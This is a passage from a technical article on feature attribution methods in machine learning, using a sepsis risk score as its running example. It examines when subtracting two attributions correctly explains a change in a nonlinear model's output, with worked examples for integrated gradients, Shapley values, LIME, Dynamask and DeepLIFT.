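# Subtracting attributions to explain a change in a nonlinear model's output

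## What it means to explain a change in a model's output

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. They produce an attribution, a list of numbers giving how much each input contributed to the output. For a credit-scoring model, the list might show that a short credit history took 40 points off an applicant's score and a steady income added 25. Often, though, people want to know why an output changed, or why it differs between two cases. A common approach is to compute an attribution for each case and subtract one from the other. Whether the result explains the change depends on the model, the attribution method and how the person asking intends to use the answer.

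Hospitals already run models that use live patient records to predict sepsis, a dangerously abnormal response to infection. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, COMPOSER, which alerts nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Suppose such a model puts a patient's risk at 50%. If the figure was 10% a few hours ago, the patient may be deteriorating badly, but if it was 90%, the patient is improving. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025) use this pair of patients in *Delta-XAI* to motivate their work on monitoring models. An attribution of the current 50% can be the same for both patients, even though the clinician needs opposite explanations.

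Clinicians ask why a model's output changed. In interviews for *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, one physician wanted to see "the vital signs or the whatever that is making the score change". Researchers sometimes answer with attributions of single predictions. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* computed an attribution at every time step after a transplant, then used heatmaps of these attributions to try to explain two rises in one patient's predicted risk of death, between days 5 and 13 and between days 52 and 68.

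Philosophers call questions like the physician's contrastive. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, reviews their work and separates contrasts over time (why was this patient at 10% this morning and at 50% now?) from contrasts between objects (why is this house worth more than that one?). On the account he builds on, a good answer cites a difference between the causes of the two outcomes and leaves out whatever they share. For example, an explanation of why a picture shows a crow and not a magpie should mention the magpie's white colouring, but not the beak and feathers, which only establish that the animal is a bird. Miller objects to giving two complete explanations because the result is longer and less relevant than necessary. Subtraction seems like the obvious remedy, since whatever the two attributions share should cancel.

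### Attribution, baseline and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution relative to a second input, the baseline. They reason that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with a situation where the cause is absent, so a method needs an input to represent that absence. For image recognition, they use a black image. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that other common choices are a row of zeros, the average of the data or a sample from the training set. No choice is right for every purpose, and *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) includes a warning that using zero or the mean is "not always a good idea".

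The freedom to choose a baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of someone whom a bank has refused a loan. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, none of the refusal is attributed to age, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. The baseline can be another real person, or the same person at an earlier time.

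Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input and $b$ for the baseline, and let $\phi_i(f, x, b)$ be the number that a method assigns to input $i$. Completeness is the property that these numbers add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i(f, x, b) = f(x) - f(b).$$

So a complete attribution already explains a difference. If the baseline patient has a risk of 1%, a complete attribution of a 50% risk accounts for the 49 percentage points between the two risks.

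Plausible methods can violate completeness by a wide margin. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) consider a firm that buys a good abroad and spends amount times price times exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. One plausible method multiplies each variable's change by the slope of the spending function at the final values. This gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, or 130.5 in total. The total is too high because the slopes at the final values are much steeper than they are over most of the change.

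### Integrated gradients and the Shapley value

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, repairs this by averaging the slope over the whole journey from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f, x, b) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input, all the inputs move together along a straight line. The method averages the slope of the output with respect to input $i$ along this line, then multiplies that average by the change in input $i$ from its baseline value. In practice, a sum replaces the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral's value.

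The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among several players. To apply it to a model, let $N$ be the set of all inputs and $S$ some subset of them. Define $v(S)$ as the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. The share of input $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i(f, x, b) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\Big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big).$$

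The fraction comes from averaging over the orders in which the inputs can be switched, one at a time, from their baseline values to their actual values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is switched, taken over all possible orders. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version, which uses a single baseline, Baseline Shapley to distinguish it from versions that average over a dataset.

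An invented linear risk score shows both methods at work. Let $L$ be the lactate in a patient's blood, in millimoles per litre above normal, $H$ the heart rate in beats per minute above normal, and $A$ the age in years above 50. The predicted risk, in percent, is

$$f(L, H, A) = 1 + 8L + 0.4H + 0.2A.$$

A patient with $L = 4.5$, $H = 25$ and $A = 15$ has a risk of $1 + 36 + 10 + 3 = 50$. The baseline sets every input to zero, which gives a risk of 1.

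For integrated gradients, the slope with respect to lactate is 8 everywhere on the line, so the average slope is 8 and lactate's share is $4.5 \times 8 = 36$. Heart rate's share is 10 and age's is 3, so the shares sum to 49, as completeness requires.

Calculating lactate's Shapley value takes four comparisons. Before lactate switches to its actual value, the score is 1 if no other input has switched, 11 if only heart rate has, 4 if only age has, and 14 if both have. Switching lactate raises these scores to 37, 47, 40 and 50, an increase of 36 each time. The four weights in the formula (one third, one sixth, one sixth and one third) sum to 1, so lactate's share is again 36.

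Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions for curved functions. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example of the cube of the sum of two inputs, with values 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the inputs 180 and 36, while the Shapley value assigns them 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216, so both methods satisfy completeness, and it can't be used to choose between them.

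### Four operations that explain a change

From here on, we compare two cases, with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each made up of a lactate, a heart rate and an age. The patient above is the second case, with $x_2 = (4.5, 25, 15)$ and a risk of 50%. A few hours earlier, the same patient had $x_1 = (0.5, 5, 15)$ and a risk of 10%. We can use an attribution method to explain this 40-point increase in at least four ways, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

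To compute the *attribution of the differenced input*, we first subtract the inputs, then feed the model $x_2 - x_1$, here $(4, 20, 0)$, as if it were a patient and explain the output. These values would describe someone aged exactly 50 with raised lactate and a fast pulse, but they don't come from anyone who was examined.

To compute the *difference of attributions*, one explains each case separately against the same baseline and then subtracts the attributions input by input. This is what people usually mean by subtracting explanations.

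The *attribution of the output difference* explains a new function, $g(x_1, x_2) = f(x_2) - f(x_1)$. This function has six inputs, because the earlier and later values of lactate, heart rate and age are separate entries, and its baseline is the pair $(b, b)$. In the example, the later entries receive 36, 10 and 3, and the earlier ones receive −4, −2 and −3. Adding the earlier and later entries for each measurement gives one share per measurement.

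The *two-point attribution* explains $x_2$ using $x_1$ as the baseline instead of an external one, so the method goes directly from the patient's earlier state to the later one.

On the linear score with a zero baseline, the four operations agree:

| Operation | Formula | Lactate | Heart rate | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution of the differenced input | $\phi(f,\ x_2 - x_1,\ b)$ | 8 × 4 = 32 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 40 |
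| Difference of attributions | $\phi(f, x_2, b) - \phi(f, x_1, b)$ | 36 − 4 = 32 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 3 − 3 = 0 | 40 |
| Attribution of the output difference, entries collected | $\phi(g,\ (x_1, x_2),\ (b, b))$ | 36 + (−4) = 32 | 10 + (−2) = 8 | 3 + (−3) = 0 | 40 |
| Two-point attribution | $\phi(f, x_2, x_1)$ | 8 × (4.5 − 0.5) = 32 | 0.4 × (25 − 5) = 8 | 0.2 × (15 − 15) = 0 | 40 |

They also explain the recovering patient's change in risk, which an attribution of the final risk cannot do. Suppose another patient of the same age reached the same final readings from a lactate of 8.5 and a heart rate of 45, for which the score gives a risk of 90%. The attribution of the final 50% is still 36 for lactate, 10 for heart rate and 3 for age, but all four operations now yield −32 for lactate, −8 for heart rate and 0 for age.

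Even on a linear model, part of this agreement depends on the zero baseline. If the baseline is instead a patient with $L = 1$, $H = 10$ and $A = 10$, whose risk is 15%, the attribution of the differenced input for the patient whose risk rose becomes 24, 4 and −2. These values add up to 26, and the −2 is assigned to age, which didn't change. The other three operations still give 32, 8 and 0, because the baseline enters twice and cancels in two of them, and the two-point attribution doesn't use it.

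### Three things called "linear"

The word "linear" turns up constantly in arguments about subtraction, with three different meanings.

The risk score above is linear in its inputs, so an extra unit of lactate adds 8 points whatever the patient's other inputs are. Deep networks are nonlinear, and Boussina and colleagues cite the ability to capture nonlinear relations among risk factors as a reason for using them.

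An attribution method is linear in the model if the attribution of a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their attributions, with the input and baseline held fixed. For example, if a hospital averages two sepsis models, and lactate's attribution is 36 points under one and 20 under the other, its attribution under the average is 28. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists linearity among the four standard axioms of the Shapley value, and Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients satisfies it too. Linearity follows from the formulas, because slopes, integrals and differences of outputs all preserve weighted sums, even when the models are nonlinear.

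Finally, the attribution can be linear in the input, so that the attribution of $x_2 - x_1$ equals the attribution of $x_2$ minus that of $x_1$. A method that is linear in the model need not be linear in the input. For example, the model $f(x) = x^2$ has only one input, so with a baseline of zero, completeness requires that input to receive the whole output. An input of 3 therefore has an attribution of 9. Doubling the model to $2x^2$ doubles this attribution to 18, while doubling the input to 6 quadruples it to 36.

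When the input goes from 1 to 3, the output rises by 8. The difference of attributions is $9 - 1 = 8$, and the attribution of the output difference and the two-point attribution are also 8. The attribution of the differenced input is $2^2 = 4$, half the change. So although integrated gradients and the Shapley value are "linear methods", that does not justify feeding differences into a nonlinear model. With several inputs, the other operations can also disagree with one another if the model contains interactions, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

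### Four meanings of "valid"

Much of the disagreement over subtracting attributions comes from people holding the result to different standards. The simplest standard is that the shares sum to the change in the output. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing, 2022) adopts it as an axiom for explaining how an output changed for one person or other unit. This standard is easy to check but weak, because a list that attributed all 40 points of the rise in sepsis risk to the patient's age would meet it.

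A stricter standard requires the shares to equal the method's own explanation of the difference function $g$, with the entries for each input combined. It tests whether a shortcut, such as reusing two existing attributions, matches the full calculation. Passing shows only consistency with the method, so any doubts about the method remain, and they are considerable. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two analysts using different methods can both meet this standard and give the clinician different lists.

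Budhathoki and colleagues also require that an unchanged input receive no share of the change. If a worker's wage goes up between two years and her education stays the same, they argue, her education did not contribute to the raise. They apply the rule to the model as well, so when a bank replaces its scoring model and a customer's details stay the same, the whole change in score is attributed to the new model. This rule is close to what Miller wants from a contrastive answer, and it rules out the list that attributes part of the change to age. The rule is less obvious when inputs interact, since a patient's age may affect how much a rise in lactate matters.

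The most demanding standard, and probably the one a clinician has in mind, is that one can use the shares to predict what would happen if someone altered an input. This standard has two versions, and the first concerns the number entered into the model. Budhathoki and colleagues treat the model as the mechanism that turns inputs into an output, so anyone can change an entry and run it again. On the linear score, putting lactate back to 0.5 lowers the risk from 50% to 18%, a drop of exactly the 32 points that lactate received. In a nonlinear model, the drop need not equal the input's share.

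The other version concerns what happens to the patient when a treatment lowers lactate. The treatment may also slow the heart, or it may improve the lactate reading without changing the infection. Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from causal effects of this kind. They point out that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that interpreting the results causally requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

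## When subtracting two explanations equals explaining the difference

On the linear risk score, subtracting the inputs and subtracting the attributions both explained the change in the patient's risk. *Delta-XAI* (Kim et al., ICLR 2026) argues that, in general, subtracting inputs fails because models are nonlinear, and subtracting attributions fails because "attribution algorithms are also nonlinear". The paper is right about inputs, but its claim about attributions is true only of some methods. It is not true of integrated gradients or the Shapley value, an exception the paper sets out soon afterwards.

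### Subtracting the inputs

In the earlier example of $f(x) = x^2$, the error grows at higher values. If the input goes from 3 to 5, the output rises by 16, from 9 to 25. The differenced input is 2, the same as for the step from 1 to 3, so the attribution is again $f(2) = 4$. Subtracting the inputs removes the starting point, but on a curve the change in output depends on it. A better attribution method can't recover the starting point, because with a baseline of zero every complete method gives 4 for an input of 2.

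The shares add up to the right total for every pair of inputs only if $f(x_2 - x_1) - f(0)$ always equals $f(x_2) - f(x_1)$. Among continuous models, only linear ones, which compute a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, have this property.

The differenced input may also describe something impossible. In a hospital model that takes raw readings, a rise in heart rate from 80 to 90 becomes a heart rate of 10, and a stable heart rate becomes 0. The training data contains few patients with such readings, so the model's output for them means little.

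### A function that returns the change

Kim and colleagues' alternative is to build a new function whose output is the change, then explain that. Their models read a window of recent data, 48 hours long in the main hospital tests. Let $W$ be the length of the window, $T_1$ and $T_2$ the times of the two predictions, and $X_{a:b}$ the readings from hour $a$ to hour $b$. The function, which they call a wrapper, is

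$$g(X_{T_1-W+1:T_2}) = f(X_{T_2-W+1:T_2}) - f(X_{T_1-W+1:T_1}).$$

Its input is the joined series, which runs from the start of the earlier window to the end of the later one. If the predictions are an hour apart, the joined series has 49 hours, of which 47 fall in both windows, one falls only in the earlier window and one only in the later. Kim and colleagues require the windows to overlap so that the two predictions share some context.

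Explaining $g$ gives the attribution of the output difference. A reading that falls in both windows is one entry here and gets one share, whereas the lactate example has separate earlier and later entries.

For models with several output classes, Kim and colleagues by default explain the class whose probability rose the most. With only two classes, explaining a patient's recovery therefore means explaining why the probability of *no* sepsis rose. A reading that lowered the risk of sepsis gets a positive share, so anyone comparing a recovery with a deterioration needs to check which class each explanation refers to.

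The wrapper requires a new explanation for each pair of times. A day of hourly predictions has 24 predictions but 276 pairs, so explaining each prediction once and subtracting as needed would take much less computation.

### Why subtraction gives the same answer for linear methods

Let $z$ be the joined series, $b$ a baseline of the same length, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the earlier and later windows. Let $f_{\text{early}}(z)$ be the model's output on the first $W$ hours of $z$ and $f_{\text{late}}(z)$ its output on the last $W$ hours, so that $g = f_{\text{late}} - f_{\text{early}}$.

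1. If the attribution method is linear in the model, its attribution of this weighted sum (the weights are 1 and −1) is the same weighted sum of attributions. For each hour $t$,
$$\phi_t(g, z, b) = \phi_t(f_{\text{late}}, z, b) - \phi_t(f_{\text{early}}, z, b).$$

2. The function $f_{\text{late}}$ accepts the whole joined series but doesn't use the hours that have dropped out. Integrated gradients gives those hours zero, because the slope with respect to them is zero. The remaining hours get the shares they would get if we explained $f$ on the later window alone, since the straight line from $b$ to $z$ moves them along the same straight line as before. The Shapley value behaves the same way: switching an unused hour to its actual value changes nothing, so it doesn't affect the average increase from switching any other hour. The same reasoning applies to $f_{\text{early}}$ and the newest hours.

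3. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the first and last $W$ hours of $b$. Substituting gives
$$\phi_t(g, z, b) = \phi_t(f, x_2, b_2) - \phi_t(f, x_1, b_1),$$
where an hour outside a window counts as zero for that window.

The right-hand side is the difference of attributions. The model can be a deep network full of interactions, because no step uses its shape.

The argument has three requirements. The method must be linear in the model. Inputs the model doesn't use must get zero attribution, and including them must not change the other attributions. The two windows' baselines must also be parts of a single baseline, so that any reading the windows share has the same baseline value in both. This last condition holds if the baseline is the same at every hour, such as zero or a patient's average heart rate. It can fail if the baseline varies with position in the window. A reading from 2 p.m. may be the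 newest in the earlier window and the second newest in the later one, and the two positions may have different baseline values. Giving each window its own copy of the reading avoids the conflict, but the function being explained then has more inputs.

The proof doesn't use completeness, although Kim and colleagues' conference slides summarise the result as applying to "linear and complete methods". A method can be both linear and complete and still fail, as the next example shows.

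### New hours, shared hours and dropped hours

For a complete method with a fixed baseline, Kim and colleagues split the change in the output into three parts:

$$f(x_2) - f(x_1) = \sum_{\text{new}} \phi_t(f, x_2, b) + \sum_{\text{shared}} \big[\phi_t(f, x_2, b) - \phi_t(f, x_1, b)\big] - \sum_{\text{dropped}} \phi_t(f, x_1, b).$$

Hours only in the later window contribute their whole share of the later output. Hours in both windows contribute their later share minus their earlier share, which Kim and colleagues call a delayed effect. Hours only in the earlier window contribute the negative of their share of the earlier output.

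Consider an invented model with a two-hour window, where $o$ is the older reading and $n$ the newer one:

$$f(o, n) = n^2 + on.$$

The readings at hours 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 4. The first window gives an output of $4 + 2 = 6$ and the second gives $16 + 8 = 24$, so the output rises by 18. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns the squared term to the newer reading and splits the product equally between the two.

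| Hour | Status | Share of earlier output | Share of later output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dropped | 1 | none | −1 |
| 2 | Shared | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | New | none | 20 | 20 |
| Sum | | 6 | 24 | 18 |

We can check this against the wrapper by writing $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ for the three readings, so that $g = h_3^2 + h_2 h_3 - h_2^2 - h_1 h_2$. Integrated gradients gives hour 3 a share of $16 + 4 = 20$, hour 2 a share of $4 - 4 - 1 = -1$ and hour 1 a share of $-1$, which match the last column. Hour 2 has a nonzero share even though its reading never changed, because the reading moved from the newer position to the older one.

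Kim and colleagues prove the three-part formula by writing out completeness for each window against the same baseline, subtracting one equation from the other so that the baseline's output cancels, and then grouping the hours. The proof requires only that the attribution method satisfy completeness, so the formula also holds for very bad methods that do.

A correct total doesn't show that the right hours got the credit. For example, a method that always gives the whole output to the newest hour is linear in the model, and it is complete when the baseline's output is zero. Subtraction gives hour 2 a share of −6 and hour 3 a share of 24, which sum correctly to 18. But applied to $g$, the same method gives all 18 to hour 3. The two answers differ because the method breaks the second condition. When it explains $f_{\text{early}}$ on the joined series, it credits hour 3, which $f_{\text{early}}$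 doesn't use.

### What happens when the baselines differ

If the two windows have different baselines, the baseline outputs no longer cancel. The subtracted shares of a complete method then sum to

$$\big[f(x_2) - f(x_1)\big] - \big[f(b_2) - f(b_1)\big].$$

If we measure each window against the one an hour earlier and subtract the attributions, the shares sum to the latest hourly change in the model's output minus the hourly change before it. The earlier window is still a reasonable baseline, and Kim and colleagues consider it. A row of zeros doesn't describe a realistic patient, and the same patient's window from an hour earlier is probably the most realistic comparison.

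Suppose a patient's risk is 30%, 40% and 50% at three successive hours. The risk rises by 10 points in both steps, so the shares for the last step sum to zero. If the risk instead goes from 10% to 50% and stays there, the shares for the last step sum to −40, although the risk didn't change in that step. These sums measure whether the patient is getting worse faster, which isn't what the clinician asked.

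Kim and colleagues correct the total by computing attributions for both windows against both baselines. For each baseline, they subtract the earlier attribution from the later one, which cancels the baseline's output, and then average the two results. This procedure is part of SWING, their proposed method for hospital monitoring.

Baselines are also the reason Kim and colleagues could not run GradSHAP on the wrapper $g$. GradSHAP averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn at random from the data. For a 48-hour model, each draw is a 48-hour window, but the joined series has 49 hours. They found that the baseline for $g$ would depend on which of the two windows was in use, which violates completeness. They therefore ran GradSHAP on $f$ twice, with a shared baseline, and subtracted the results.

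Drawing 49-hour baselines from real data would give them the right length, but the attributions would usually still have the wrong total. Completeness on $g$ makes them sum to $g(z) - g(b)$, which equals the patient's change in risk only if $g(b)$ is zero, and risk usually changes over a stretch of real data too. With a shared 48-hour baseline, the total is right, but the attributions explain the version of $g$ in which each window has its own copy of every reading. So the paper uses the difference of attributions as its remedy for GradSHAP, although it opens by rejecting that difference as a general approach.

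### Which methods are linear in the model

A method's name or family is a poor guide to whether it is linear in the model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP methods for estimating Shapley values, defines a class of "additive feature attribution methods". Sarpong and Commey place integrated gradients, LIME, DeepLIFT and several others in this class. "Additive" here means that the explanation is a sum with one term per input, and those terms need not depend linearly on the model.

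| Method | What it does with the model | Linear in the model | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, fixed baseline | Averages slopes along a line | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, fixed background data | Averages differences between outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies one slope by the input | Yes | Not in general |
| Occlusion | Takes one difference between outputs | Yes | Not in general |
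| LIME without feature selection | Fits a weighted regression to outputs | Yes, for fixed samples and weights | Not in general |
| Absolute gradient | Removes the sign of a slope | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | Sets negative values to zero | No | No |
| Sparse LIME | Selects a few inputs, then fits | No | No |
| FIT | Measures a divergence between predictions | No | No |
| Dynamask | Searches for the best mask | No | No |

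Whether the Shapley value meets every condition of the proof depends on how missing inputs are filled in. If their values come from fixed background data, it does. Another version replaces missing inputs with values that are likely given the known ones. This version is still linear in the model, but an hour outside the window can receive credit because it helps predict the hours inside it. Unused inputs then affect the shares, so subtracting two explanations may not match an explanation of $g$.

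Linearity alone does not ensure that the difference between two attributions equals the change in output. For $f(x) = x^2$, gradient times input, which is a linear method, gives $5 \times 10 = 50$ at an input of 5 and $3 \times 6 = 18$ at an input of 3. The difference is 32, exactly what the method gives for $g$, but the output rose by only 16.

Occlusion, which replaces an input with a reference value and records how far the output falls, can miss a change altogether. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a small network whose output levels off once the sum of two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero. If both inputs rose from 0 to 1, the output rose by 1, but occlusion attributes none of that rise to either input, whether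 we subtract the two explanations or explain $g$ directly.

LIME perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them, giving more weight to perturbed copies close to the original. Without feature selection, the coefficients are

$$(Z^\top \Pi Z)^{-1} Z^\top \Pi\, y,$$

where $Z$ records the perturbations, $\Pi$ holds the weights and $y$ lists the model's outputs. The model enters only through $y$, so LIME is linear in the model as long as the perturbations and weights stay the same. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that with enough samples the coefficients follow an explicit formula, built from the algorithm's settings and averages involving the model. To make subtraction match $g$ exactly, an analyst should perturb the joined series once and use the same perturbed copies for both windows. Separate runs on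 each window use different neighbourhoods, and the weights may change with the number of inputs.

Feature selection breaks the equality. Suppose LIME gives lactate 5 and heart rate 4 for the later prediction, and lactate 1 and heart rate 4 for the earlier one. If LIME can keep only one input each time, and dropping the other doesn't change the remaining coefficient, it reports only lactate (5) for the later prediction and only heart rate (4) for the earlier one. Subtracting these gives lactate +5 and heart rate −4, but the −4 comes entirely from the selection, since heart rate's full coefficient is 4 both times. The wrapper $g$ has full coefficients of 4 for lactate and 0 for heart rate, so sparse LIME on $g$ reports only lactate, with 4.

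Taking absolute values or clipping causes similar problems. If the slope for a shared hour was −3 and is now 3, the difference between the absolute gradients is zero, but the slope of $g$ is 6. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, has both signed and absolute versions. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, and that taking absolute values first destroys this property. Users therefore need to know which version their software computes.

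Grad-CAM makes heatmaps for image classifiers by adding up a network's feature maps, weighted by their effect on a class score, then clipping negative values to zero. Suppose that, before clipping, one spot in an image has a value of 1 for "crow" and −2 for "magpie". The heatmap for the difference between the two class scores is 3 at that spot, but subtracting the two clipped heatmaps gives 1.

FIT, a method designed for time series, scores a reading by comparing the model's predicted probabilities before and after replacing the reading with a substitute value. By default, it compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence involves logarithms and is never negative, so it can't be linear in the model. It is also defined for probabilities, whereas the outputs of $g$ can be negative and sum to zero across classes.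 Kim and colleagues therefore adapted FIT to use $f$ directly instead of the wrapper.

A version of integrated gradients can fail to be linear. Guided integrated gradients, for example, uses the model's gradients to choose a path from baseline to input. Sarpong and Commey explain that the attributions along any path sum to the change in the model's output from baseline to input, so the method is complete. But the method may choose different paths for $f_{\text{late}}$, $f_{\text{early}}$ and $g$, in which case subtracting the attributions for $f_{\text{early}}$ from those for $f_{\text{late}}$ is not guaranteed to give the attributions for $g$.

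### How Dynamask builds a mask, and why masks don't subtract

Kim and colleagues' main example of a failed subtraction is Dynamask, which Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) introduced in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*. It produces a mask that assigns every measurement at every time step a number between 0 and 1, where values near 1 mean the measurement is important to the prediction. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) describes the search for this mask as a "preservation game" that aims to hide as much data as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original.

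To hide a reading, Dynamask blends it with nearby readings of the same measurement. In one version, a reading $x_{t,i}$ with mask value $m_{t,i}$ becomes

$$m_{t,i}\, x_{t,i} + (1 - m_{t,i})\, \mu_{t,i},$$

where $\mu_{t,i}$ is the measurement's average over a window around time $t$. A mask value of 1 leaves the reading alone, and a value of 0 replaces it with the average. Other versions use a Gaussian blur or average only over past readings.

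The method then looks for the mask $M$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_e(M) + \lambda_a \mathcal{L}_a(M) + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_c(M).$$

The first term measures how much the prediction changes when the model receives the partly hidden data. Crabbé and van der Schaar use the squared error for regression and the cross-entropy for classification. The second term pushes a chosen fraction of the mask values towards 1 and the rest towards 0 by sorting all the values and comparing them with a list of zeros followed by ones. An optional third term penalises jumps in importance from one time step to the next. A user who doesn't want to choose the fraction can search for the smallest one that keeps the error below a threshold.

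The example of the patient whose risk rose from 10% to 50% shows what goes wrong. In a simplified version of the method, the mask keeps exactly one reading and sets the others to their baseline of zero. For the later prediction, keeping only lactate gives a risk of 37%, 13 points below the original 50%. The error is 39 points for heart rate and 46 for age, so the mask is 1 for lactate and 0 for the others. For the earlier prediction, keeping only lactate gives 5%, 5 points below the original 10%. The error is 7 points for heart rate and 6 for age, so the mask is again 1 for lactate and 0 for the others.

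Subtracting the masks leaves zero for all three measurements, although the risk rose by 40 points. Running the same search on the difference function, with separate entries for the earlier and later readings, correctly selects the later lactate. Keeping that reading preserves 36 of the 40 points, and every other choice misses the rise by at least 30 points.

All four operations gave the same result for this risk score under integrated gradients and the Shapley value, so the failure comes from the mask. Doubling the risk score wouldn't change either simplified mask, so the method isn't linear in the model. Mask values also have no sign. If a reading's mask value falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the reading has become less important for reproducing the prediction, but it may have raised the risk, lowered it or left it unchanged. Kim and colleagues confirmed with measurements on hospital data that subtracted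 Dynamask masks explain changes badly.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

Two methods are hard to classify because their attributions can depend on the network's implementation as well as the function it computes. DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a baseline input. Its Rescale rule divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input to get a multiplier, then combines the multipliers backwards through the network. The method is complete, meaning that its attributions sum to the difference between the network's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

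Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function. Write $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for the larger of $x$ and 0. The networks are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

For the input $(3, 1)$ and a baseline of zero, the output of both networks rises from 0 to 1. In the first, the value entering the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, so the multiplier is one half, and the inputs' contributions of 3 and −1 become 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1, and the contributions are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. This calculation uses DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, and its results depend on how the network is written, which contradicts Sarpong and Commey's listing of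 DeepLIFT with that rule as unaffected.

Linearity in the model is therefore undefined for DeepLIFT until the combined model's network is specified. If $g$ consists of two copies of the original network followed by a subtraction, DeepLIFT passes the contributions through the subtraction with weights of 1 and −1, and the result equals the difference of attributions. This construction allows Kim and colleagues to count DeepLIFT among the linear methods. Rewriting or merging the two copies may break the equality even though $g$ returns the same outputs.

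Software can also introduce errors, because DeepLIFT programs keep a list of nonlinear operations that need special treatment and treat everything else as linear. In *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, a tutorial for tangermeme, a library that analyses DNA models, a wrapper multiplies the network's outputs by their softmax, a function that converts scores to probabilities. Because this operation wasn't on the list, the attributions added up to a total that was off by about 0.7 to 1.4. Adding it reduced the error to less than a millionth and removed a weak DNA pattern that the faulty attributions had highlighted. Tangermeme warns users about this error, but the widely used Captum library returned the same faulty attributions without a warning. A wrapper that only subtracts is safe, but one that also converts scores to probabilities should be checked for this error.

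Shrikumar and colleagues often prefer to explain the score before the model converts it to a probability, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Subtracted attributions then sum to the change in the score. On the log-odds scale that many classifiers use, a rise from 10% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 90% are equal changes of about 2.2, so the attributions can't be read as percentage points of risk.

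Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the network's output among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the inputs. Under its basic rule, each neuron's share is proportional to its contribution. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original rules, without adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor. Sarpong and Commey report a similar result only for ReLU networks without constant terms. In those cases, the method is linear in the model.

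Other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, which affects the subtraction at the end of $g$. For the patient whose risk rose from 10% to 50%, the basic rule gives 50 points to the later copy of the network and −10 to the earlier one, so subtraction works. A rule that counts positive contributions double gives the two copies about 44.4 and −4.4. These still sum to 40, but every share further down differs from what subtraction gives. The basic rule has to divide by zero if the two risks are equal.

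## Why inputs that did not change can receive credit

For integrated gradients and the Shapley value, subtracting two attributions gives the same result as explaining the difference function. The result can still look odd because it can assign part of a change to an input that had the same value in both cases, sometimes with a sign suggesting that the input pushed the output in the wrong direction.

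### An unchanged factor in a product

Sun and Sundararajan give an example from online advertising in which an advertiser's weekly spending is $f(x, y) = xy$, where $x$ is the number of clicks and $y$ is the average cost per click. If there are 2 thousand clicks in each of two weeks and the cost per click rises from 1 dollar to 3, spending rises from 2 thousand dollars to 6 thousand.

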